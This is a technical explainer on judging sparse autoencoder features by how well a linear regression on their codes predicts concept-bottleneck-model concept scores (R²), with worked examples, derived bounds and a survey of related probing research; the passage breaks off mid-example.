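# Predicting human-defined concepts from sparse autoencoder codes: what regression and R² measure

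## Background: learned features, human-defined concepts and the need for a comparison

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, hoping to break those signals into pieces that a person can understand. The method is attractive because nobody has to list the pieces beforehand, but this also means there is no correct list to compare the result against. One check is to measure how well a linear regression on the SAE's output predicts the strength of concepts that people have already defined, such as the colour of a bird's wing. The score is R², the share of variance that the regression explains. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) introduced this measure for image models and named it regression predictability.

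### Activations and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a neural network turns an input image into a list of numbers, called the layer's activation for that image. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the activation at the end of the last block has 2,048 entries. Single entries are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have entries, and that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. An activation would then be a sum of a few directions from a very large set.

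An SAE tries to recover that stock. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activation a into a longer vector z, the SAE code. In the TopK design, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to GPT-4, the code is

z = TopK(E(a − b))

where E is a learned matrix, b is a learned offset, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets all the others to zero. The second half, the decoder, goes back from the code to an approximation of the activation:

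â = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each coordinate of z is a latent. Its value is the strength of one feature on this input, and the vector d it multiplies is that feature's direction. The m directions form the dictionary. Training adjusts E, b and the directions to minimize the squared distance between â and a over a large set of inputs. Rocchi and colleagues write the reconstruction for a whole dataset, without the offset, as A ≈ ZD, where each row of A is an activation, each row of Z is a code, and each row of D is a direction.

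TopK fixes the number of active latents. Older designs set negative values to zero and penalize the total size of the code, which pushes most latents to zero without fixing how many stay active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of this older kind on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest SAE had about 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on average per token (a word or piece of a word). One latent responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

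The dictionary size, m, is the number of latents, and the expansion factor is m divided by the length of the activation vector. Rocchi and colleagues use an expansion factor of 2 unless they state otherwise, which gives 4,096 latents for ResNet-50. They set the share of active latents to 0.005, so about 20 latents are active for each image.

### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), by contrast, people choose the concepts first, and the model makes its decision from its predictions of those concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the approach in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested it on knee x-rays and photographs of birds. The bird dataset, CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, annotated for 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. A CBM for this task scores the attributes and then predicts the species from those scores.

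In the version that Rocchi and colleagues compare with SAEs, both steps are close to linear. For concept i, the model computes

ĉᵢ = σ(wᵢ · a + bᵢ)

where a is the activation of a frozen image network, wᵢ is a learned direction, bᵢ is a learned offset, and the sigmoid σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A linear classifier then turns the vector of concept scores into a prediction of the species. The reason to build a model this way is that a person can inspect the scores, and can also correct them. If the model scores "bone spur" high on an x-ray and the radiologist can see that the spot is an artefact, she changes that one number and the prediction changes with it.

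### Label, concept activation and direction

"The concept" can refer to a human label, the CBM's score or a vector, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

The human label is an annotator's judgment that an attribute is present or absent. In CUB, a single crowd worker judged each photograph. Koh and colleagues found these judgments noisy and replaced them with a majority vote per species, keeping 112 attributes. For example, if more than half of the crows have black wings in the data, every crow gets the label "black wings". Rocchi and colleagues dropped uncertain annotations, took the same kind of vote and kept 168 attributes. Their labels for ImageNet, a much larger collection of everyday photographs, came from a vision-language model rather than human annotators, and 3,545 concepts remained after filtering.

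The concept activation ĉᵢ is the score that the CBM gives one concept on one image, and it can differ from what a person would see in the image. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the species-level labels with the original judgments of each photograph and found that they agreed on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Restricting the comparison to the most certain annotations raised agreement only to about 84%. Koh's bird models, however, had a concept error of about 3% against the species-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues argue that accuracy so far above 82% requires a model to predict attributes that are typical of the species but hidden in the photograph, which it can do only by picking up cues to the species.

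They also tested this directly with a model that computes each concept score from a small patch of the image, and found that scores for body, wing and tail concepts peaked on the bird's head. When they trained classifiers on the per-photograph human labels alone, the best one named the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with 72.79% for the ResNet-50 CBM of Rocchi and colleagues. The two figures rest on different concept lists, and part of the gap may come from real visual detail about the attributes that a yes-or-no label omits, as Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge. Still, these concept activations seem likely to carry a good deal of information about species beyond the attributes they are named for. Joint training, the default in the concept-cones experiments, probably adds to this, because it tunes the concept scores for both the labels and species prediction.

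The direction wᵢ is a vector in activation space that is the same for every image. For a given image, the concept activation depends on both this direction and an offset. If wᵢ · a equals 2 for some photograph, the concept activation is 0.88 with an offset of 0 and 0.50 with an offset of −2. SAE latents behave similarly, and in a TopK SAE a latent with a positive value is still set to zero if k others are larger. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, conclude that a direction alone does not specify a concept, and define a concept instead as the set of inputs to which it applies.

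Regression predictability measures how well concept activations can be predicted from sparse autoencoder codes. It depends on human labels only through the training of the CBM, and on directions only through the values they help compute.

### Why reconstruction cannot settle the matter

An SAE's training objective does not by itself show whether its latents are interpretable, so researchers need a separate standard. Templeton and colleagues describe their objective, a mix of reconstruction and sparsity, as a proxy for interpretability, and say that they would not know whether they had balanced the two well. Gao and colleagues give an extreme case in which an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly while being as sparse as possible. A researcher would learn nothing from this dictionary, because it would just have a direction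 for each point in the space.

The difficulty also arises with finite dictionaries. Statisticians call a problem *non-identifiable* when its data and objective leave several answers equally good, and dictionary learning is a standard example. If every bird in a dataset with a red breast also has a black head, and the two features always appear at equal strength, then the activations contain only multiples of u + v, where u and v are the features' directions. A dictionary can reconstruct these activations with separate latents for u and v, with a single latent for u + v, which is sparser, or with any other pair of directions that has the same sum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that when two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

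In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. Latents have no natural order, so they paired the latents of the two SAEs in the way that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. 42% of latents were shared between SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% between SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B. When they trained SAEs with nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

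Many of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and that description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. The closest latent that the matching found in the other SAE responded to characters embedded inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, but that it is a mistake to treat the result as the network's own list of features.

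The share of latents that recur across seeds depends on the SAE's design. Earlier work on GPT-2, using smaller SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty, found that seeds shared more than 90% of latents. Paulo and Belrose also saw more overlap with that type than with TopK, and less overlap in larger dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites two findings that suggest a milder reading of the instability. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by the features stay similar even when the features differ. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features carry little predictive signal and fall into groups that recur from run to run. If so, runs differ mostly in the directions they learn within a region of the space, and much less in which regions they cover.

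Ghosh and colleagues separate reconstruction from feature identity more cleanly by training SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and comparing each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The gap in reconstruction was modest at 5 million tokens and very small at 25 and 50 million. The features were much slower to match the reference. In one set of SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features strictly matched at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. A researcher who measured only reconstruction error would have judged the 50-million-token SAE fully trained, even though most of its features did not yet match the reference.

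All of these experiments use language models. Citing earlier work, Rocchi and colleagues report the same kind of instability in image models and argue that it does more harm there. A person can read the words that activate a latent in a language model, but has to work out what the pictures that activate a latent in an image model have in common.

### The CBM as a partial reference

Rocchi and colleagues propose using the concepts from a CBM, which is supervised, as a standard for judging SAEs. These concepts are chosen by people, and a linear map can read them from the network's activations. If an SAE has found a sensible dictionary for the same activations, that dictionary should contain the CBM's concepts. Rocchi and colleagues call this the containment hypothesis. They also give it a geometric form, which uses the cone of a dictionary, the set of all vectors that can be built by adding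 its directions together with weights of zero or more. The direction of each CBM concept should lie in or near the SAE's cone, and a small number of SAE directions should be enough to build it.

The comparison deliberately penalizes an SAE for missing CBM concepts but not for having latents that resemble none of them. An SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation, including lighting, background and anything else the network encodes, while the CBM covers only the concepts its annotators listed. Even if each of the 168 bird concepts matched exactly one latent, the matches would involve only about 4% of the SAE's 4,096 latents. Absent information can't explain a missing concept, because Rocchi and colleagues attach both models to the same frozen layer, so the CBM computes its concept scores from the same vector the SAE is trying to reconstruct.

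One objection to this standard is that networks may use categories for which people have no word. Zhang and colleagues build their framework on the premise that the human and machine sets need not coincide. This is a good argument against demanding full agreement, but a weaker one against asking for containment. The evidence on what bird CBMs respond to raises a more serious problem. If a score named "wing colour" partly tracks species, then an SAE that recovers the score has recovered that mixture, and the recovery alone doesn't show how much of it was wing colour. Rocchi and colleagues describe CBM concepts as biased by the vocabulary and annotations behind them, and treat a match as agreement with one particular reference.

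A researcher can check containment of directions from the two dictionaries alone, without running any images. But two directions can lie close together and still produce different activations on real inputs, for the reasons given above, so the regression test uses the activations themselves. For each image in a dataset, the SAE produces a code and the CBM produces a list of concept activations. The test measures how much of the variation in the concept activations a linear map can predict from the codes alone.

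## How the regression test is computed

The calculation starts from two tables, each with one row for each of n images. Z contains the SAE codes, with one column for each of m latents, and C contains the concept activations, with one column per concept. For ResNet-50 on CUB, at an expansion factor of 2, Z has 4,096 columns and C has 168.

### Fitting the map

For each concept j, the regression predicts the concept activation from the code:

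pⱼ = uⱼ + β₁ⱼz₁ + β₂ⱼz₂ + … + βₘⱼzₘ

The intercept uⱼ and the coefficients β are the same for every image. Ordinary least squares finds the values that minimize the sum of squared differences between predictions and concept activations over the images. The SAE and the CBM do not change during the fit.

Each coefficient helps predict only one concept, so fitting all 168 concepts at once is the same as running 168 separate regressions. The whole map has 4,096 × 168 = 688,128 coefficients, plus the intercepts. Coefficients can be negative, unlike the weights in the containment test on directions, which must be zero or more. For example, a regression could predict "black wings" by adding several latents for dark birds and subtracting a latent for dark birds with pale wings.

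The best coefficients are often not unique. If a latent is inactive on all n images, any coefficient for it works equally well. If two latents are always proportional to each other, only their combined contribution matters. The predictions for those n images are the same whichever solution the software returns, but predictions for new images can differ.

### The values of R²

For a single concept, the score is

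R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the concept's mean)

A made-up case with four images and one latent shows the arithmetic. Least squares gives the rule p = 0.2 + 0.3z.

| Image | Latent | Concept activation | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

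The squared errors add up to 0.04. The mean concept activation is 0.5, and the squared deviations from it add up to 0.40. R² is therefore 1 − 0.04/0.40 = 0.9.

R² is 1 when every prediction is exact, and 0 when the predictions have the same total squared error as predicting the concept's mean for every image, which requires no SAE. Because R² is computed from squared errors, a high value can make the predictions seem more accurate than they are. At an R² of 0.9, the typical error is still about 32% of the concept's standard deviation, and at 0.95 it is about 22%.

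R² is negative when the predictions have a larger squared error than predicting the concept's mean for every image. This cannot happen if the researcher fits by least squares with an intercept and computes R² on the images used for fitting. Setting every coefficient to zero and the intercept to the concept's mean gives an R² of exactly 0. Least squares minimizes squared error over all choices of coefficients and intercept, so its R² on those images is at least 0.

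R² can be negative if the regression has no intercept or is scored on new images. Suppose the latent in the example were active on the first image only. Without an intercept, the fit would have to predict 0 for the other three images, and R² would be about −0.48, compared with 0.53 with an intercept. Now suppose the rule p = 0.2 + 0.3z is scored on two new photographs. The latent is inactive on the first, which has a concept activation of 0.7, and equals 2 on the second, which has a concept activation of 0.3. The rule predicts 0.2 and 0.8, so R² is −5.25. Some software also uses the label R² for the squared correlation between predictions and concept activations, which would be 1 here even though the rule ranks the two images in the wrong order.

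### One score for many concepts

Rocchi and colleagues report a single R² for all concepts together. Their formula adds up the squared errors over every image and every concept, adds up the squared deviations in the same way, and only then divides. This pooled R² is a weighted average of the separate scores, where vⱼ is the variance of concept j:

pooled R² = Σ vⱼR²ⱼ / Σ vⱼ

The weights follow from the definition. A concept with variance vⱼ and score R²ⱼ leaves a variance of (1 − R²ⱼ)vⱼ unexplained, and pooling adds these remainders. With two concepts of very different variance, the effect is large:

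| | Variance | R² | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.025 |
| Concept B | 0.01 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Pooled | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.035 |

The plain mean of the two scores is 0.45. The pooled score is only a little below concept A's score, even though the regression has learned nothing about concept B.

Low variance usually means that a concept is rare. If a concept activation is close to 1 on a fraction f of the images and close to 0 on the rest, its variance is about f(1 − f). The variance is highest, at 0.25, when the concept applies to half of the images, and falls to 0.01 when it applies to about one image in a hundred. An attribute that holds for 10 of the 200 bird species has a variance of roughly 0.05. On ImageNet, a concept that belongs to one of the 1,000 classes has a variance of about 0.001, so 250 such concepts together weigh as much as one that applies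 to half of the images.

A pooled R² can hide poor predictions for many low-variance concepts. If 118 of the 168 bird concepts have a variance of 0.25 and an R² of 0.97, and the other 50 have a variance of 0.01 and an R² of 0, the pooled R² is 0.95 and the plain mean is 0.68. A reader who saw only the pooled R² would have no reason to suspect that the regression fails for nearly a third of the concepts.

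Pooling can be reasonable, though, because a plain mean gives every concept equal weight, including those the CBM has barely learned. For such a concept, the CBM gives nearly the same activation to every image, so the little variance that remains may be mostly noise. On new images, a single concept with nearly constant activations can also have a very negative R² and pull the mean down. Reporting each concept's R², or at least the distribution, avoids having to choose between the two averages.

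Researchers can also easily make this choice by accident. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the standard R² function returns the plain mean for several targets by default, and pools them only if the user selects variance weighting. If a researcher first rescales every concept to a variance of 1, the pooled formula also gives the plain mean.

### Choices that change the score

The choice of images used for scoring probably affects R² the most. In-sample R² is computed on the images used in the fit, and it rises with the number of latents even when they carry no information about the concepts. Held-out R² is computed on other images and can fall if the regression has fitted chance patterns in the first set. It also depends on how the images are split. CUB has roughly 60 photographs per species and gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels, so a regression can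 do well on new photographs just by identifying species that were in the fit. Holding out entire species would remove that advantage.

Penalizing the coefficients is another way to limit overfitting. Ridge regression adds the sum of the squared coefficients, multiplied by a constant λ, to the quantity being minimized. The lasso uses the absolute values instead, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so the prediction uses fewer latents. Either penalty lowers in-sample R² but may raise held-out R². In the four-image example, ridge with λ = 4 and an unpenalized intercept halves the coefficient from 0.3 to 0.15 and reduces R² from 0.9 to about 0.68.

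With a penalty, R² depends on the scale of the latents. Doubling a latent and halving its direction leaves the SAE's reconstruction unchanged, and ordinary least squares still gives the same R². With ridge regression, doubling the latent while keeping λ at 4 changes the example's R² to 0.86. Researchers who use a penalty therefore need to report whether they standardized the codes first.

The regression target can be the concept activation or the raw score w · a + b that the CBM feeds into the sigmoid. The sigmoid compresses the extremes, so raw scores of 4 and 8 become 0.982 and 0.9997. Failing to distinguish them adds little error to a regression on concept activations but a large error to a regression on raw scores. In the example, switching to raw scores lowers R² from 0.90 to 0.84. In a real network, the switch could easily raise R², because the raw score is a linear function of the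 activation a and the sigmoid output is not. The switch also changes how much weight each concept gets in a pooled R², because the variance of a raw score has no upper limit.

Rocchi and colleagues specify a linear regression and the pooled formula. They define the CBM's code as the sigmoid output, which suggests that they predict concept activations rather than raw scores. They don't mention a data split, a penalty or an intercept for the regression. Ordinary least squares seems the natural reading, since they mention no penalty here but do use the lasso for a different measure, which rebuilds concept directions from SAE directions.

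One reported result suggests that R² was computed on the same images used to fit the regression. For ResNet-50 on CUB with 8,192 latents, the mean R² over three random seeds is 1.0000. Predictions for unseen photographs would almost never be that exact, but least squares reaches an R² of 1 on the images it was fitted to once there are enough latents relative to the number of images. This is only an inference, and the experiment's code would be better evidence.

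Small differences between published scores deserve caution. Rocchi and colleagues compare six SAE designs on the same bird task and report R² between 0.967 and 0.974. When they trained a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents on three seeds, the standard deviation of R² was 0.0078, slightly more than the 0.007 gap between the best and worst designs, so ranking the designs by R² on this task would not be very informative.

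### Earlier versions of the idea

Predicting something known from a network's internal signals is an old method. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the frozen output of each layer of an image network. They used its error to measure how easily the classes could be separated at that layer. Keeping the probe linear limits what it can compute, so its success reflects information already present in the layer in a simple form. Linear probes tend to do well on the late layers of image networks. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) cites strong linear readouts from the models CLIP and DINO to support keeping its SAE encoders and decoders linear.

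Regression predictability is a linear probe that takes the SAE code as input instead of the activation, and predicts another model's output instead of a human label. This target is a continuous number, so the result is an R² rather than a percentage of correct answers.

A closer precedent is the DCI framework, which Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. They used computer-generated images of a teapot whose exact colour and viewing angle they knew, and trained regressors to predict these factors from a model's code. The prediction error measured informativeness, the only one of the three DCI scores that corresponds to regression predictability. The other two are disentanglement, which is high when each coordinate of the code helps to predict only one factor, and completeness, which is high when each factor needs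 only one coordinate.

R² has a similar role in research on identifiability, which studies when a model can recover the hidden variables that generated its data. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) used the R² of a linear regression to test whether a learned representation matched the true variables up to a linear transformation. It used a separate measure, based on correlations, to test the stronger claim that individual coordinates matched individual variables. The same R² supports a weaker conclusion when the targets come from a CBM, because they are only the CBM's estimates, whereas the experimenters in both lines of work knew the true values.

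### Reconstruction R²

SAE papers often report a different R², sometimes under the name "explained variance", for how well the SAE rebuilds the activation:

reconstruction R² = 1 − (sum of ‖a − â‖²) / (sum of ‖a − ā‖²)

Here ā is the mean activation over the images, and each sum is over all the images. Other papers report the same information as a normalized error. Gao and colleagues, for example, divide the squared error by the error of always predicting the mean activation, so a normalized error of 0.1 corresponds to a reconstruction R² of 0.9.

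The formula has the same structure as the pooled R² for concepts, but for ResNet-50 the targets are the 2,048 unnamed entries of the activation. The predictions come from the SAE's own decoder, which was trained together with the encoder, so training shaped the codes to make this prediction easy. Training did not involve the concept activations, so it did not shape the codes to make the regression test's predictions easy.

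Some SAEs are trained to reconstruct the activations of other networks as well as those they encode. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a single set of latents for three vision models. At each training step, they encoded the activations of one randomly chosen model and decoded the codes into the activations of all three. This gives a linear map from one network's codes to another's activations, much like the regression test's map from SAE codes to a CBM. But the target is still an unlabelled activation, and the codes are trained to fit it, as in an ordinary SAE.

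Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues question whether a good score of this kind shows that a latent has the same meaning in each model, and they evaluate reconstruction separately from concept alignment. They trained SAEs with 8,192 shared latents on DINO and on CLIP's image and text encoders, using a loss that rewarded reconstructing each model's activations from the other models' codes. Even with this loss, when active latents were selected separately for each model, 48.8% of the latents were in use for only two of the three. Those latents could not represent the same concept across all three models.

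Reconstruction R² and regression predictability are related. The SAE and the CBM take the same input, so an SAE that reconstructs it accurately has preserved much of the information the regression uses.

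## Why good reconstruction alone produces a high R²

An SAE that reconstructs activations well will usually also do well on the regression test, whatever its latents mean. The CBM's raw scores are linear in the activation, and the SAE's reconstruction is linear in the code. The raw scores are therefore linear in the code, apart from an error caused by what the SAE failed to reconstruct.

### From reconstruction error to R²

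This derivation goes beyond the paper by Rocchi and colleagues, but it needs only the definitions of the two models. Let e be the reconstruction error, so that

a = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + e

For a concept with direction w and offset c, the raw score is s = w · a + c. Substituting for a gives

s = (w · d₁)z₁ + (w · d₂)z₂ + … + (w · dₘ)zₘ + w · e + constant

Each w · dⱼ is a single number that stays the same from image to image, so this is a regression formula with ready-made coefficients. Apart from a constant, which the intercept absorbs, it misses the true score by w · e. On the images in the fit, least squares does at least as well as this formula. The unexplained share of the variance therefore has an upper limit:

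1 − R² ≤ Var(w · e) / Var(w · a)

Suppose the raw scores for "black wings" have a variance of 4 across a set of photographs, and w · e has a variance of 0.4. The SAE has lost 10% of the variance along w, so R² is at least 0.90, even if none of the latents are interpretable. The same lower bound holds for a pooled R², with both variances summed over the concepts.

The coefficients w · dⱼ come from the two trained models, not from the regression data, so the formula also works on new photographs if the SAE reconstructs them equally well. A regression fitted to too few photographs can still fail to find these coefficients and do worse on new photographs.

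In the experiments of Rocchi and colleagues, R² and reconstruction improved together. They trained a TopK SAE on ResNet-50 activations for the bird photographs and computed their metrics every five epochs (passes through the data) up to epoch 75. R² rose overall as the training loss fell. Codes with more active latents, which can usually reconstruct more accurately, also had higher R² on the bird task. For a vision transformer, another kind of image network, R² rose from 0.75 with about 0.1% of latents active to 0.96 with about 8% active. Neither experiment shows that better reconstruction caused the increase, because longer training and denser codes also change other things.

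*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves a related point for linear autoencoders. Rotating the code and adjusting the decoder to match leaves every reconstruction unchanged, and any linear predictor on the old code has a counterpart on the new one with identical outputs. A predictor limited to one or a few latents may have no such counterpart. For example, suppose one latent tracks a concept exactly and a second latent is unrelated to it but has the same variance. After a 45-degree rotation, each new latent alone has an R² of 0.5 for the concept, while the two together still have an R² of 1. Real SAEs need sparse codes, which rules out most rotations, but the R² of a regression on the whole code is the same whether the concept is in one latent or spread across two.

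### The raw-activation baseline

Predicting raw scores from the activation itself gives an R² of 1, because s = w · a + c is already a linear formula in the entries of a. For ResNet-50, the activation is 2,048 numbers that few people would call interpretable, yet their R² is the highest an SAE could reach.

If an SAE has an R² of 0.95 on raw scores, a linear map from its code misses 5% of the variance that a linear map from the activation would capture. The score measures how much information about the concept the code preserves, so a high score doesn't show that the SAE isolated the concept.

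*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compared linear probes on a model's full activation with individual SAE latents. One task was to predict the angular reconstruction error, which is how far off an estimate of a particle's direction is. The probe reached an AUC of 0.925, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but no single latent passed the validation criteria for this task. The information might still be spread over many latents. A regression on the whole code could check this, but a high score would not change the result for single latents.

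### Where the bound stops applying

The bound applies to raw scores. For sigmoid outputs, which Rocchi and colleagues appear to use, the raw-activation baseline can fall below 1, depending on how the raw scores are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a linear fit to them explains about 98% of the variance in the concept activations when their standard deviation is 1, and about 84% when it is 4. As the standard deviation grows further, the sigmoid approaches a yes-or-no step and the share falls towards 2/π, or about 64%. For a concept that applies to only 5% of images, the corresponding limit is about 22%. If all the entries of the activation are jointly normal, a linear fit to the full activation explains no more variance than a fit to the raw score alone.

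A linear map may do much better on real activations, because they often form clusters. In the extreme case, the raw score takes only two values, so a straight line passes through both points and R² is 1. Researchers therefore need to measure the baseline for each network and set of concepts.

An SAE can also beat the raw activation on sigmoid outputs. The encoder is nonlinear, since it sets most latents to zero, and a latent that switches on above some threshold can resemble a sigmoid more closely than a straight line does. Take four images with raw scores of −6, −2, 2 and 6, which the sigmoid turns into concept activations of about 0.002, 0.119, 0.881 and 0.998. Compare the raw score as a predictor with a latent that is 0 on the first two images and 1 on the last two:

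| Predictor | R² for raw scores | R² for concept activations |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| On/off latent | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The on/off latent loses a fifth of the variance in the raw scores but predicts the concept activations better. An SAE may get a higher R² than the raw activation just because its latents work as thresholds. If R² is computed on the same data used to fit the regression, the code also has an advantage because it has more coordinates.

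Good average reconstruction doesn't guarantee a high R² for every concept either, because the bound depends on the error along w. If a concept's direction carries 1% of the total variance, an SAE can discard that direction completely and still have a reconstruction R² of 0.99. More generally, if the direction carries a share q of the total variance and the reconstruction R² is r, the most that follows is

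1 − R² ≤ (1 − r) / q

With r = 0.9, a direction that carries 20% of the variance has an R² of at least 0.5, and a direction that carries 10% or less has no guaranteed minimum. An average direction among the 2,048 dimensions of ResNet-50's activation carries about 0.05%. These bounds assume the worst case, in which all of the error falls along one direction, and real errors are probably spread more widely.

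Still, the errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) noticed in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that SAEs tend to learn features of higher magnitude, and they reproduced the effect in toy models. A code that reconstructs well on average could therefore omit a visually subtle attribute that changes the activation only slightly.

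Poor reconstruction also doesn't force R² to be low, because the bound sets only a minimum. Suppose an SAE's reconstructions vary in the right way but only half as much as they should. The error then has a quarter of the activation's variance, so the bound guarantees only that R² is at least 0.75. But the regression can double its coefficients and reach an R² of 1. This kind of shrinkage is common enough that *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a measure that compares the length of the reconstruction with that of the original activation.

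Replacing a trained SAE's decoder with random vectors would ruin reconstruction but leave the codes unchanged. R² would also stay the same, because the regression never uses the decoder. This helps explain why SAEs with random parts can also do well on related probing tests, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found.

### What a low R² establishes

A low R² supports a firmer conclusion than a high one. Rearranging the bound shows that the SAE's reconstruction has lost at least a share 1 − R² of the variance along w. If the in-sample R² on raw scores is 0.6, the reconstruction has lost at least 40% of that variance, and no linear map from the code can predict the scores better on those images. A linear map from the activation would have predicted them perfectly, so the loss must have happened in the encoding.

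For sigmoid outputs, this conclusion requires a comparison with the raw-activation baseline. Rocchi and colleagues report R² between 0.74 and 0.79 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using 8,192 latents and a wide range of sparsity levels. These scores don't establish that the encoding lost about a quarter of the concept information, because many of the 3,545 ImageNet concepts are probably rare, and a linear map from the raw activation might also predict rare concepts poorly. The encoding would have lost very little if the raw activation scored 0.80 on the same images, but the loss would be substantial if it scored 0.98.

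*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) trained separate linear classifiers on the features of three vision models and on SAE codes for those features, to distinguish 100 classes of everyday images. The classifiers were fairly accurate in general but less accurate for CLIP, on the original features as well as on the SAE codes. The weakness was therefore present before the SAE was applied, but someone who looked only at the codes could easily have blamed the SAE.

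A code can also have a low R² for a concept and still contain information about it. Suppose a concept is present when exactly one of two latents is active, and all four combinations of active and inactive are equally common. The linear R² is 0, although a small nonlinear network could predict the concept perfectly. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a similar gap in activations before the SAE encodes them, when they combine a few features from a large set. Linear probes can fail on new combinations of features even when a nonlinear method could still distinguish them. Losing linear access is still a failure for an SAE, since the appeal of the code is that people can read features from it directly.

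### Probes on SAE codes and on raw activations

Researchers have compared SAE codes with raw activations most thoroughly in language models, using human labels as the target instead of a CBM's outputs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each prompt, they took Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token. They trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes.

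SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already had the other methods. For each of the 113 tasks, they selected the method that did best on validation data, which was an SAE probe on 14 tasks. The average test score was slightly lower than without the SAE option.

An SAE code can't contain information that the activation lacks, because the encoder computes the code from the activation alone. SAE probes can outperform probes trained on the activation only if the code puts the information in a form that is easier to learn from. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this to matter most when training data is scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled, so they also tested those conditions. They found no meaningful average benefit in any of them, and got similar results on a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B.

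The probes used at most 128 latents from dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million, so these results don't measure how much information the encoding destroyed. Some of the gap must come from the latents left out, and probes improved when they could use more latents. SAEs with more active latents per token also gave better probes, while dictionary size made little difference, roughly as expected if very sparse codes discard useful information.

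Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, using each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same pooling on 60 of their datasets, the SAE win rate rose to 19.6%. They then gave the baselines a better way to combine tokens, and the win rate fell to 8.7%.

Gallifant and colleagues came closer to the regression test by training probes on the entire SAE code. They also combined tokens and reduced each latent to on or off, and their probes beat the baselines on safety-related datasets. But those baselines used only one token, so it's hard to tell how much of the advantage came from the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found that reducing latents to on or off made their own probes worse.

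They also found that a latent can predict a concept very well on one set of inputs and poorly on another. The best latent for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English test sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, where it didn't respond to the phrase at all. Similarly, an R² measured on one collection of images might not hold on another.

Newer SAEs have changed this only slightly. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced a design that beat the available baseline SAEs on SAEBench's probing tasks, at both layers and both sparsity levels it tested. The improvement over the same kind of baseline was marginal on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that several SAE designs aimed mainly at better reconstruction were often hard to tell apart on their other tests.

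## Why a high R² does not show that single features match concepts

A regression on the whole code can predict every concept perfectly even if no single latent tracks any of them. Rocchi and colleagues prove this with a constructed example (Proposition 5), and it is one of their reasons for reporting R² together with other measures.

### A perfect score without a matching latent

The example has m concepts. Each is present in half of the images, independently of the others, and its activation c is 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. The SAE has m latents. Latent j adds up all the concept activations and counts its own concept slightly more:

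zⱼ = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ + εcⱼ

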